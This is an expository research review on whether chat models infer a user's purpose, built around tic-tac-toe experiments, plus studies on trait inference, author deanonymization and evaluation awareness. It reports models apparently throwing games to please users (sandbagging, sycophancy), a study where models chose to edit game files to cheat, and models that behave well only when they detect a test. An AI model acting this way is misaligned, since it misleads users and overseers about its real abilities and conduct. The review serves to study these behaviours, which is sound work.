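# Whether language models model the user and adapt to deliberate user behaviour

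## What it means for a chat model to model its user

A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that receives the text of a conversation and produces the next reply. Its only information about the user is that text and any notes the product keeps from earlier chats. A person's spelling, vocabulary, questions and mistakes give hints about who they are, how much they know and what they want. A *user model* is information about the person writing that a language model infers, holds internally and uses to choose its reply. Researchers have looked for user models using games, writing samples and measurements inside the language models.

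Suppose a user is playing tic-tac-toe against a chatbot. The user holds two squares of the top row, the third is free, and it is the user's turn, but the user types "bottom left". The user may have slipped, may have only just learned the rules, or may have seen the winning square and passed it up, either to lose or to see what the chatbot would do. Losing on purpose is an example of *deliberate behaviour*, which is something the user does on purpose that looks like something else. Other examples are feigning ignorance and planting an error as a test.

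The right reply depends on which it was. After a slip, the chatbot might offer to let the user take the move back. A beginner might like the chatbot to point out the row or offer an easier game. A user who wants to lose is best served if the chatbot blocks the row and wins as soon as it can. A chatbot that took no account of the user would do the same, so an outside observer couldn't tell from these moves whether the chatbot had modelled the user.

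If the chatbot leaves the row open and the user wins, several terms could apply. *Accommodation* is playing below strength, softening or agreeing to suit the user, whatever the cause. *Sandbagging* is performing below one's ability, so it applies only if the chatbot could have played better (some early papers use the word differently, for giving worse answers to users who seem less educated). *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It would apply if the chatbot went on to praise the user's cunning.

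### From predicting text to answering someone

Developers build a chat model in stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the internal numbers of a neural network until it predicts well how documents such as books, code, news and forum arguments continue. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that this task pushes a network towards guessing at writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, because these shape what people write and a rough estimate of them helps predict the next word. He claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of these states, and that these representations then drive the text the models produce.

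Andreas's demonstration used a made-up encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, others believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets. No article named its author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, then applied a simple classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token (unit of text) of articles it had not seen. The classifier identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When he started the network in the average state for one kind of author, it wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time. Real writers do not fall into such clear groups, and Andreas himself called the inferences of language models at the time error-prone.

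A pretrained network will continue any text, including a dialogue between a user and a character labelled "Assistant". Developers then train it further to make the Assistant's lines helpful. One common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare replies, a second model often learns to predict their ratings, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe this further training as refining one of the many characters that the network learned to simulate in pretraining. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

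Andreas's network guessed at a document's author and continued the text as that author would. In a chat, the user's words are evidence about the user, but the network has to write the assistant's reply. A good guess about the user improves that reply only if the network has also learned how an assistant should respond to such a person. RLHF could teach this, since raters may prefer replies that suit the person asking. It could equally teach something simpler, such as using a gentle tone whenever a message contains sad words. Whether it also teaches *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions by what a grader is likely to score highly, is a further question.

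### Detection, representation, adaptation

Someone who says that the chatbot "noticed" the user throwing the game may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Detection* means that the model can tell deliberate from accidental behaviour. Testing it requires conversations with players who were told to lose and with real beginners. The model must sort these better than chance and better than a simple program that counts words. If a deliberate loser and a beginner type exactly the same things, no method that uses only the text can separate them, so detection depends on some difference in what they type, such as a strong opening before the blunder or an odd remark.

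*Representation* means that the network holds the information internally while it composes an ordinary reply. Researchers look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a reply. They usually train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read one property from the activations. Asking the model is not enough, because the question may prompt an inference it would not otherwise have made.

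*Adaptation* means that the model acts on its information about the user. To test for it, an experimenter changes the user's purpose, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the reply changes in a direction that suits the new purpose. A better test is to alter the information inside the model directly, which researchers call *steering*, and check whether the reply changes to match.

In practice, a language model can predict another player's behaviour well and barely adapt to it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked to forecast the opponent's next move, the largest chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was right 92.1% of the time, but it played only slightly better than random. With a win worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the researchers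 measured how much reward per round each player gave up compared with the best response. Random play gives up 1.0 on average. Llama 2 gave up 0.857, and a simple learning program that kept a table of past moves gave up 0.083. Riemer and colleagues call the forecasting ability *literal* theory of mind and the adapting ability *functional* theory of mind; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the same distinction under the "knowing-doing gap". These models are old, and newer ones may well exploit such an opponent, but a correct answer about the user still doesn't prove that the answer had any part in the model's behaviour.

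Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a similar gap between representation and adaptation. He wrote pairs of messages in which a person shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages end in identical words, and only the preceding clause shows whether the person wants the work appreciated or criticised. In a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, a probe identified the person's wish perfectly, even in phrasings excluded from its training, on which a word-counting classifier did no better than chance. Yet the model respected the wish for appreciation in only 65% of its replies and otherwise offered feedback that nobody had asked for. Steering raised the figure to 98%, but it also cut the share of replies with criticism from 77% to 7% when the person had requested criticism. The wish was readable in all six models of the main comparison, but three of them failed to act on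 it reliably. This is one researcher's work on smallish models and mostly templated messages, so the percentages may not carry over to large commercial systems, but the design shows how to measure representation and adaptation separately.

### Traits, skill and purpose

"Information about the user" covers things that change at different speeds. *Traits* such as age, education or native language are stable. *Skill at the task* is narrower, since a law professor may be bad at tic-tac-toe. *Present purpose* is what the person wants from this exchange, and it can change from one message to the next.

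Work on personalised chatbots does not always capture what the user is trying to do. One prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tells a model to extract a user's attributes from a transcript, and says each should be stable and general, not a one-time statement. Such a profile would probably leave out a user's wish to lose a particular game. The assistant's prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) could capture that wish, because it lists emotional state, expertise and communication style, and has a separate question about what the person needs right now.

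Bad moves most directly reveal a chess player's skill, and a network can learn to track skill without being explicitly trained to. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. The larger network was not given players' ratings, yet a linear probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%.

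A user's purpose is harder to infer than their skill, because a missed win could mean that the user is weak or that they meant to miss. For illustration, suppose that beginners take an open win half the time, deliberate losers never do, and one in fifty of these players is trying to lose. Each missed win then doubles the odds that the user is losing on purpose, so the probability is about 4% after one missed win, 14% after three and 57% after six. A single game of tic-tac-toe can supply at most three misses, because a player has at most five moves and can't win before the third. A model that guessed "beginner" after one game would be making the sensible guess, but it would be wrong about the users who were losing on purpose.

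Networks do seem able to infer a sender's purpose when the context reflects it honestly. In another of Kwon's tests, the messages implied what the sender wanted without stating it. For example, a message might mention that a birdhouse was a birthday present for the sender's mother, or that it was going into a portfolio. Probes identified the implied wish with 87 to 95% accuracy across the six models, compared with 65% for word counting. However, none of these senders was pretending. Someone who deliberately loses a game gives misleading evidence, and a model that tracks only skill will underestimate them.

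### Four explanations for a reply that fits

Suppose the chatbot does leave the top row open, and the user, who was secretly hoping for an easy win, is pleased. One explanation is *inference about purpose*, meaning that the model inferred from the conversation what the user wanted and chose its move accordingly. If so, its play should become gentler or harsher when the user's conduct points to a different aim, even if the user's tone stays the same.

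A *reaction to surface wording* could produce the same move without any such inference. Certain words bring out a softer style regardless of who writes them or why. In *ai compassion tictactoe* (2025), for example, several Claude models went easier on a scripted player whose greeting mentioned a hard day, though the script chose its moves at random whatever the greeting. Researchers can test for this by changing the words while keeping the meaning, and by changing the meaning while keeping the words as similar as possible. In a version of Kwon's test whose wording gave the answer away, the probe was perfectly accurate even in the network's early layers. After he removed that cue, accuracy at the same depth fell to 74%, and the probe could recover the sender's wish only from deeper layers.

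A model may also miss a move through *plain incompetence*. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed an obvious win at tic-tac-toe against another language model, so it was not going easy on a human. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, measured how often models make such errors against a perfect player. Most of the smaller models made between four and twelve mistakes per hundred moves at tic-tac-toe. The strongest models in the study, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played it almost perfectly, but at Connect Four each lost all ten of its games against a search program of moderate strength. A missed block by a small model is therefore almost no evidence that it is adapting to the user. The same miss by a large model is better evidence at tic-tac-toe, but uninformative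 at Connect Four.

A model can play badly even when it has the information to play well. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the move a human of that rating would make. The researchers picked positions that it gets badly wrong at low ratings and right at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, the network chose the best move 82.8% of the time at the lowest ratings, up from 14.4%, so the earlier layers already held the information needed for a good move. Because Maia-2 is given the rating, the experiment does not show whether a chat model would weaken its own play after judging an opponent's skill. Still, an experimenter who wants to rule out incompetence has to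 measure the model's strength in the same positions under other conditions.

The last candidate is *continuation of a pattern*. A network trained to continue documents will tend to continue a badly played game badly, because such documents usually continue that way. Karvonen's larger chess network won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, but only 16.7% when he began each game with twenty random moves. He suggests that the network treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted more weak play. Unfamiliar positions may account for part of the drop, but adding a "high skill" direction to the activations brought the win rate back up to 43.2%, so the network still had at least some of the lost strength. This tendency may well be weaker in a chat, since further training gives the Assistant a character that does not depend on how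 the game has gone. An experimenter can check this by replacing the earlier blunders in the transcript with competent play, keeping the user's stated aim, and seeing whether the chatbot still lets the user win.

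## Games against a user who plays badly

As of October 2026, no controlled study appears to have compared how a chat model treats a user who plays badly on purpose with how it treats one who can't play better. The little direct evidence comes from an experiment in which a scripted user's mood changed between games but its way of choosing moves didn't, and a forum thread about why OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe. Both involve old models, and nobody seems to have repeated either with the models of 2026. Newer work has measured how well current models play and read an opponent, which helps in guessing what a repeat would find.

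### A hard day and an easier game

Zack Witten published the experiment with the hard-day greeting on his website in April 2025. He gave Claude, Anthropic's chat model, a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer writes before the user's first message) that placed it on an online gaming server. Claude could chat or play as it liked, but was instructed not to print the board or announce a winner, because it tended to get both wrong. A scripted user then made small talk as someone having either a cheerful day or a hard one. The script played first, took the same corner in every game, and picked its later moves at random from the legal ones. Witten ran 1,000 games per model and compared the results after the two greetings.

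| Model | Change after the hard-day message |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | The human won almost 10% more games, at the expense of Claude's wins and of draws |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | Claude won 10% fewer games, some of which became human wins and some draws |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Effects of middling size |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | A small effect that may be noise |
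| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No visible effect |

Witten seems to mean percentage points, so 10% is ten games in every hundred. Even with just 500 games per greeting, chance would typically shift the difference between two win rates by only about three points. Luck could therefore easily explain a shift of two or three points, but not one of ten.

Witten calls the Opus results noisy and possibly biased. Opus sometimes ignored the system prompt and announced that the human had won, mostly after the hard-day message. When Witten's program could not find a move in Claude's reply, it played a random one for Claude, so some of Opus's extra losses may come from those random moves. The other models had these problems much less, so the October 2024 Sonnet is the clearest case of accommodation in the data.

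The two users' play gave Claude no reason to treat them differently, so the words about the user's day must have changed the results. Witten's experiment therefore shows Claude reacting to a stated mood. No user in it lost on purpose, so it can't show whether Claude would notice someone doing that.

It also leaves open how the extra losses came about. A careful player never loses at tic-tac-toe, so nearly every human win required a mistake by Claude, and a sad message could produce mistakes in two ways. Claude might hold back, or it might spend its reply consoling the user and lose track of the board. One way to tell them apart would be to copy the conversation just before a mistake and ask the copy for the strongest move. If the copy names the block that Claude failed to make, then Claude could have found it. Witten reports only final results, so his figures don't settle this. (Whether a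 model that does hold back ought to admit it is a separate question, about honesty.)

The null result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not mean that the model didn't adapt to the user. The model also won fewer games overall, which broke a trend of newer Claude models losing less often to the cheerful user. It may have been worse at the game, or it may have gone easy on everybody who played like a beginner. In the second case, it would have gone equally easy after both greetings, so the comparison would have shown no difference.

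Rada and Lisý had three newer models, the strongest in their benchmark, play 100 games each against a program that moved at random, with no small talk. GPT-5.4 won 95, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 93 and GLM-5.2 won 92. Nearly all the other games were draws, which are sometimes unavoidable because a random mover can block by luck. So terrible play alone does not seem to make strong models throw games, at least when nothing suggests that the opponent is a person with feelings. A repeat of Witten's experiment with one of these models would start from a win rate above 90%, so a drop of ten points would be easy to see.

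### Losing to the same fork

RohanS, a user of the forum LessWrong, had already beaten o1 at tic-tac-toe when he tested whether it could learn from its losses within a single chat. He used a *fork*, a move that creates two threats at once. If X holds the top-left corner, the centre and the square between the top-left and bottom-left corners, X can complete either the left column or the middle row, and O can block only one. RohanS repeated the same strategy and won every time. He urged o1 more and more strongly to try something new and to stop making the same mistake. It tried other moves, seemingly at random, and some were mirror images of moves that had already failed.

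In the last game, o1 finally defended correctly and was one move from completing a column. Instead of blocking it as he normally would, RohanS deliberately built another fork to see whether o1 would get confused. The model conceded, although it could have won immediately. RohanS reports similar results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he spent less time testing.

A commenter who reproduced the losses asked whether o1 was sandbagging, reasoning that losing a zero-sum game might be the best strategy for a model trained to maximise human approval. Another asked whether ChatGPT, as a "people pleaser", was losing to make the user happy.

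RohanS had told o1 that he would be happy if it stopped losing in the same way, which counts against this idea. A model that used his words to work out what he wanted would have tried to draw. The idea is plausible only in a weaker form, in which o1 has a trained habit of letting people win whatever they say. It would then be accommodating users without modelling them.

People in the thread tried two ways of removing the motive. In one, the user claimed to have built a tic-tac-toe engine, asked to test it against the best possible play, and offered to relay the moves. The model still lost, even though there was no human opponent whose feelings it could spare. But the user had also said they thought the engine played perfectly, so a flattering model might lose in order to agree. The test would have been cleaner if the user had said they suspected a flaw in the engine.

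In the other, a commenter asked the model to play optimally, to show a class of computer science students that perfect play always ends in a draw. The class was made up, but the story made a draw the desired result. The model lost. The commenter then asked again for optimal play and, in case the model had been imitating a weaker AI, told it that it was the most capable AI in the world and that the task was trivial. That game ended in a draw, but when the commenter regenerated one of the model's replies, the new reply lost the game. Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same conversation can produce a sound move once and a blunder the next time, and a single draw is weak evidence of how well the model plays.

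Instructions about winning can also affect whether a model chooses to cheat, not just how hard it tries. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a tic-tac-toe game already lost to a fork and asked three models what they would do. They chose to edit the game's files in 0 to 6% of replies when told only that their aim was to win, and in 77.3% when told that they always find a creative way to win.

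#### Inability

Both checks are weak because each rests on a handful of games, but they agree with what researchers know about language models and forks. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models on tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning. The models chose the best move at most 8% of the time without this training and 27 to 76% of the time with it, depending on the model and the training set-up. Their activations clearly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, and the second became much clearer during training. The activations represented strategic facts, such as a forced block or a fork, only faintly, even after training. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board only about 57% of the time, so they had little grasp that such boards are equivalent. A player with that weakness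 would offer the mirror image of a losing line as a new idea, as RohanS saw o1 do. This is only an analogy, since these models are tiny next to o1.

How well a model plays also depends on how long it works on each move. In a test by Rada and Lisý against a perfect player, GPT-5 mini chose an optimal move 75.8% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 92.2% at its high one. A chat product that saves on computation may play like a novice even if the underlying model can do better.

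This explanation now rarely applies to the strongest models. Against the same perfect player, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games, GPT-5.4 lost four and GLM-5.2 lost nine.

#### Past losses

Another commenter wondered whether o1 kept losing because the chat already contained lost games, and it was continuing the pattern as Karvonen's chess network does. Someone replied that this was likely in a network that has had only pretraining, but that they expected a chatbot to improve over several games before it got worse. As a test, they suggested inserting a line that congratulates the user on beating the first-level AI and introduces a Tic-Tac-Toe Master as the next opponent. If the network had learned from the earlier games but was stuck writing a weak character, the Master should play better.

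Nobody in the thread reports trying this, but *Pigeonholing* (2026) partly supports the idea. In its tests, strong models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse at mathematics and 40% worse at coding when earlier turns of the chat contained mistakes. The most relevant mistakes here are the assistant's own, when the user leaves them uncorrected. RohanS's chat was somewhat different because he objected to o1's mistakes.

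Evidence closer to RohanS's case comes from *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), which studied whether small models repeat a game move that has just failed. The models repeated their own likely mistakes less often when the failed attempt stayed in the record than when the researchers deleted it. They still repeated them often, and the paper advises against relying on an instruction not to repeat a move. Only a filter that barred previously failed moves from the output removed almost all exact repetition. If o1 worked the same way, the record of its losses would have helped it slightly, and RohanS's urging would have done little.

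The simplest explanation for the repeated losses is therefore that the model could not play better. This accounts for the games in which the user asked for a draw, without assuming a hidden motive. Earlier errors may have made its play worse.

The concession is harder to interpret. It followed the only move in these records that a user knew was bad. o1 had lost every earlier game in which it was forked, so it may have treated the new fork as another defeat without checking its own column for a win. It might also have misread the board, though one commenter who suspected a perception problem doubted this after trying o1 pro. Or it might have been letting him win. The simplest check would have been to paste that board into a fresh chat and ask for a move. If o1 took the win, the earlier games had contributed to the concession in some way, and if it conceded again, it could not see the win.

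### Reading an opponent who wants to win

The early Llama model could predict a repetitive rock-paper-scissors player's moves but failed to exploit them, which is no longer typical. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against simple programs that played by fixed rules, although neither could exploit the most complex one.

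*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used rock-paper-scissors programs of increasing sophistication as opponents. The simplest formed no beliefs about the other player's thinking, and the most sophisticated took into account what the other player expected it to do. Each participant played 40 rounds against each of three such programs. GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the program it faced and did better than the human participants.

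In both studies, a model picked up how its opponent played and used that to win. Neither included an opponent who was trying to lose, and both scored the model only on winning, so it had no incentive to infer why the opponent played that way.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) comes closest to a test of hidden states. It uses a simplified game of hide-and-seek in which both players choose one of two hiding places each round. The seeker scores if the choices match, and the hider scores if they differ. The model's opponents are programs with known rules, so the researchers always know what each program believes about the model and how likely the program is to make each move. They can therefore separately score the model's moves, its forecasts of the opponent's next move, and its account of the opponent's beliefs.

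GPT-5.4 was given records of past rounds and asked to choose. When it was also given the opponent's true beliefs, it made the best choice in 96.3% of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7% without them. It was poor at inferring those beliefs from the records, with a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice that of a constant guess (0.013). The samples are small, but GPT-5.4 was much better at using the opponent's beliefs than at inferring them. If the same holds in ordinary chats, a model could respond sensibly to a user who says "I'm trying to lose" but might miss that purpose in a user who doesn't mention it.

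### How much a missed win proves

A missed win is weak evidence of intent unless we know how often honest players miss. The earlier calculation assumed that beginners miss half of their wins. This one, also with invented numbers, compares different kinds of honest player. Suppose that one user in 20 loses on purpose, and that such a user passes up an available win 95% of the time. If a model has watched one user pass up three wins over several games, we can then estimate how likely it is that the user did so on purpose.

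Before any evidence, the odds that the user is losing on purpose are 1 to 19. Each missed win multiplies those odds by 0.95, the chance that a deliberate loser would miss it, divided by the chance that an honest player would. If honest players are careless beginners who miss 20% of their wins, each miss multiplies the odds by 4.75, and three misses raise them to about 5.6 to 1, a probability of about 85%. If honest players move at random and miss 80% of their wins, each miss multiplies the odds by less than 1.2, and three misses raise the probability only from 5% to about 8%.

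The 80% is realistic for a player who moves at random. Five squares are empty before the first player's third move, so if only one of them wins, a random choice misses it four times out of five. Witten's script moved at random, so a model that suspected his user of losing on purpose would have done so without enough evidence.

The probability that a user is missing wins on purpose also depends on the mix of honest players. If half of them are careless beginners and half move at random, that probability is about 15% after three misses, because most users who have missed three wins are random movers. If all the honest players moved at random, it would take 18 missed wins before intent became more likely than not, compared with two if they were all careless beginners.

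Other moves are more revealing. Someone who loses reliably has to see the winning square to avoid it, whereas a random mover will sometimes take it by accident. Taking one win therefore divides the odds that the user is losing on purpose by four if the alternative is a random mover, and by 16 if it is a careless beginner. Evidence of skill raises those odds. RohanS had beaten o1 repeatedly before he left the column open. Suppose a player that good misses a block 5% of the time when trying to win and 95% of the time when trying to lose. With the same starting odds, one missed block raises the probability of intent to 50%. On these assumptions, o1 had far better grounds for suspicion in its last game than any of the Claude models had in Witten's.

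A chatbot has to estimate the user's skill before it can do any of this, whereas the chess network is given a rating and imitates a player of that strength. Each deliberate blunder may lower the chatbot's estimate.

### The missing experiment

A fairly simple experiment would settle the matter by putting a model in the same game position several times, each time after showing it different evidence about the user.

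The position could be the one from the opening example, in which the user needs one more square to complete the top row. It is the model's turn, and it has no winning move, so it must block or risk losing. The moves that led to this position are the same every time, and only the three earlier games in the same chat differ.

| Earlier games | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Honest beginner | Recorded games by real novices, with their ordinary slips |
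| Random mover | Legal moves chosen by chance, as in Witten's script |
| Deliberate loser | Sound openings and good defence, then passed-up wins |
| Announced intent | The deliberate loser's games, with a message in which the user admits to losing on purpose |

The researchers would choose games in which the user passes up the same number of wins and the model plays well and wins every time. This holds the amount of bad play constant and keeps the model's own past losses from making it play worse. Recorded human games are a better source for the beginner's moves than scripts, because a model may notice a script and behave differently.

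The most informative comparison would be between the beginner and the deliberate loser, who have played equally badly but want opposite things. A model that inferred what each wanted might leave the row open for the beginner, as a kindness, and would block the deliberate loser, who wants to lose. A model that habitually goes easy on weak players would leave the row open for both. An incompetent model would miss the block about as often with every user, even in a chat with no earlier games.

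Having the user announce the intent to lose can also show why a model fails to adapt. If the model adapts when the user admits to losing on purpose, but not when the user's moves are the only evidence, then it can use the information but failed to infer it. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-5.4 when the hidden information was an opponent's beliefs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made no mistakes in the games that Rada and Lisý ran against a perfect player, would be a good choice of model, as would GPT-5.4, which chose an optimal move 98.1% of the time. Testing a model that rarely errs also takes fewer trials. If a model normally errs in 2% of such positions, about 135 trials with each history would usually be enough to detect a rise to 10%. A model that normally errs in 12%, as GPT-5 nano did, would need about 325 to detect a rise to 20%. The researchers should use the same reasoning setting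 throughout.

Studies of such games would need to record both the move and the model's view of the user, and the order matters because asking a model about its opponent before it moves can change how it plays. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write down its estimate of the opponent before choosing, it scored about nine points more per 50-round match as the hider but had no clear advantage as the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, did far worse with this longer format against a simple opponent, though the comparison differed in other details too. Sohail and colleagues asked three models to predict the opponent's choice first, and all three earned more.

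The model should make its move without being asked about the user. The researchers would then copy the conversation as it stood before the move and ask the model, in the copy, how likely it is that the user is a beginner, is moving at random or is losing on purpose. They could score the answers for accuracy and compare the result with that of a simple program that only counts missed wins. If the model scores higher, it has used subtler evidence, such as the quality of the user's openings.

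Because the question may itself prompt the answer, the researchers would also need to probe the model's activations while it chooses its move.

Two variations seem worth the extra effort. First, the researchers could disguise the game. In one of the versions that Rada and Lisý tried, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, and the three strongest models all played it perfectly. If a model goes easy on beginners at tic-tac-toe but not at the number game, it may be drawing on associations with tic-tac-toe, which adults often play with children, sometimes letting them win. Second, the researchers could add Witten's cheerful and hard-day messages to each history. If a user has had a hard day and is trying to lose, the model serves them best by blocking the row, so a model that leaves it open is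 probably responding to the sad message alone.

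## What models infer from a user's writing, and whether they notice a test

A chatbot can see hundreds of choices of word, spelling and subject in a few paragraphs of a user's prose, compared with at most five of the user's moves in a game of tic-tac-toe. Researchers have used such writing to test whether a model can guess stable traits, such as sex or education, and lately whether it can name the author. Among the purposes a user might have, they have most closely studied testing, where someone writes a prompt to see how the model reacts.

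### Guessing traits

The basic method uses texts by people who have stated the facts that the model has to guess. An informal experiment from 2024 used essays from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid. The researchers showed GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about 300 words by each person and asked a question with fixed answers, such as whether the author was male or female. They compared the probability the model assigned to each answer with a baseline that always assigned each answer its share of the population. GPT-3.5 did much better than the baseline on sex, ethnicity and college education, but no better on sexual orientation or whether the author was over 30.

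GPT-3.5 correctly guessed the author's sex for 86% of OKCupid profiles. Around 60% of the site's users listed themselves as men, so always answering "male" would have been right about that often. The profiles may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers also tested it on newer essays that students had written on set topics. It was right 80% of the time on those, so memory can't explain most of the result.

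The failure on age is less informative than it looks, because OKCupid's users were mostly young, the question split them at 30, and people on dating sites who have just turned 30 have a reason to understate their age. Later work did recover age. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from a language model's internal state alone, with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median. Synthetic authors may reveal their age more clearly than real ones do.

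A model with web access can look a person up instead. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave GPT-4o and o3 the X usernames of 1,384 survey participants and asked for their age, gender, politics and social class. They report moderate to high accuracy. But on dummy accounts the researchers set up, the models' guesses about gender and politics relied on names and profile pictures, so these results are a poor guide to what a chatbot could infer from someone's messages.

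### How predictable a person becomes

Age and sex usually matter less to a good reply than what the user believes or wants. The OKCupid researchers chose demographics because the data existed, and they proposed a more general measure, in which a model understands a person better the less that person's words surprise it. If a model gave a word probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a one-in-eight chance has a surprise of 3 bits. A researcher would average the surprise over a new text by one person, then see how far the average falls as the model is shown more of that person's other writing. Averaging over many people and texts would give each model a curve of surprise against the amount of writing shown.

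Such a curve would need a control, because earlier text on the same subject makes the next text easier to predict, whoever wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss on a message is 4.0 bits per token with no context, 3.7 after 2,000 words by a stranger on the same subject, and 3.5 after 2,000 words by the same person. Only 0.2 bits of the 0.5-bit drop would then reflect anything about the person. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses a related quantity, based on how well the style of one text carries over to another, to judge whether two texts share an author. This method did substantially better than asking the model directly at similar model sizes, and it improved as models grew.

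The same arithmetic can show how much a user's words depend on their purpose. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict what people type to chatbots. They measured its *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits, or roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. On 8,011 conversations from a collection outside its training data, perplexity was 14.92 when the model saw only the conversation and 7.42 when it also saw a short summary of what the user wanted. Halving perplexity means one bit less surprise per token, which is a lot. This result probably overstates how much knowing the purpose helps, since GPT-4o wrote each summary after reading the whole conversation, and UserLM-8b had learned to expect a summary.

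### Naming the author

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Their largest set was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, for 5.4%. Fable 5.2 also identified the username behind 31% of 1,258 new Reddit comments.

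The models seem to recognise writers whose work was in their training data. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. Desai and colleagues also asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to rate how familiar each writer was, given only a name. The two models identified who wrote about 60% of texts by the writers they rated most familiar, and 1 to 4% of texts by those they rated unknown. Most chat users have published little, so a model can rarely name them and must infer what it can from their writing, as in the OKCupid study.

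Recognition draws on subject matter as well as style. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on the topic. It named at least one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked to name an author, it succeeded for 76%. Paraphrasing tests the role of style more directly. After Argon paraphrased a set of private peer reviews to disguise the reviewers, Opus 5.5 and Argon named about 15% of the reviewers, down from about 41%. Paraphrasing papers lowered Opus 5.5's rate only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

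Reports from individual users are less controlled, but some come closer to an ordinary chat. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished drafts, including something she wrote in high school. According to SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026), a friend got the same answer on another computer, and so did Piper through Anthropic's API with no identifying context. These checks matter because Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text.

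In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi got a correct name about half the time from a few short messages, two of them translated from Finnish. But one of the translated messages mentions a list of about 20 Finns, which is a strong clue. Results also vary between versions. A contributor to *Claude doesn't know who you are* noticed a regression from Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples.

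What people talk about can identify them even if they are not famous. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, removed names and links, and gave each summary to a model that could search the web. The model identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25. The researchers also tested transcripts of 33 scientists describing their work to an AI interviewer, which are much closer to a chat, and the model correctly identified nine. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't run such a search during a conversation, but the transcripts evidently contained enough information to identify some of the scientists.

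None of this involves guessing what the writer is trying to do. A model could know that a particular law professor wrote a message without realising that the professor was feigning ignorance.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Developers worry about it because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then misbehave with real users.

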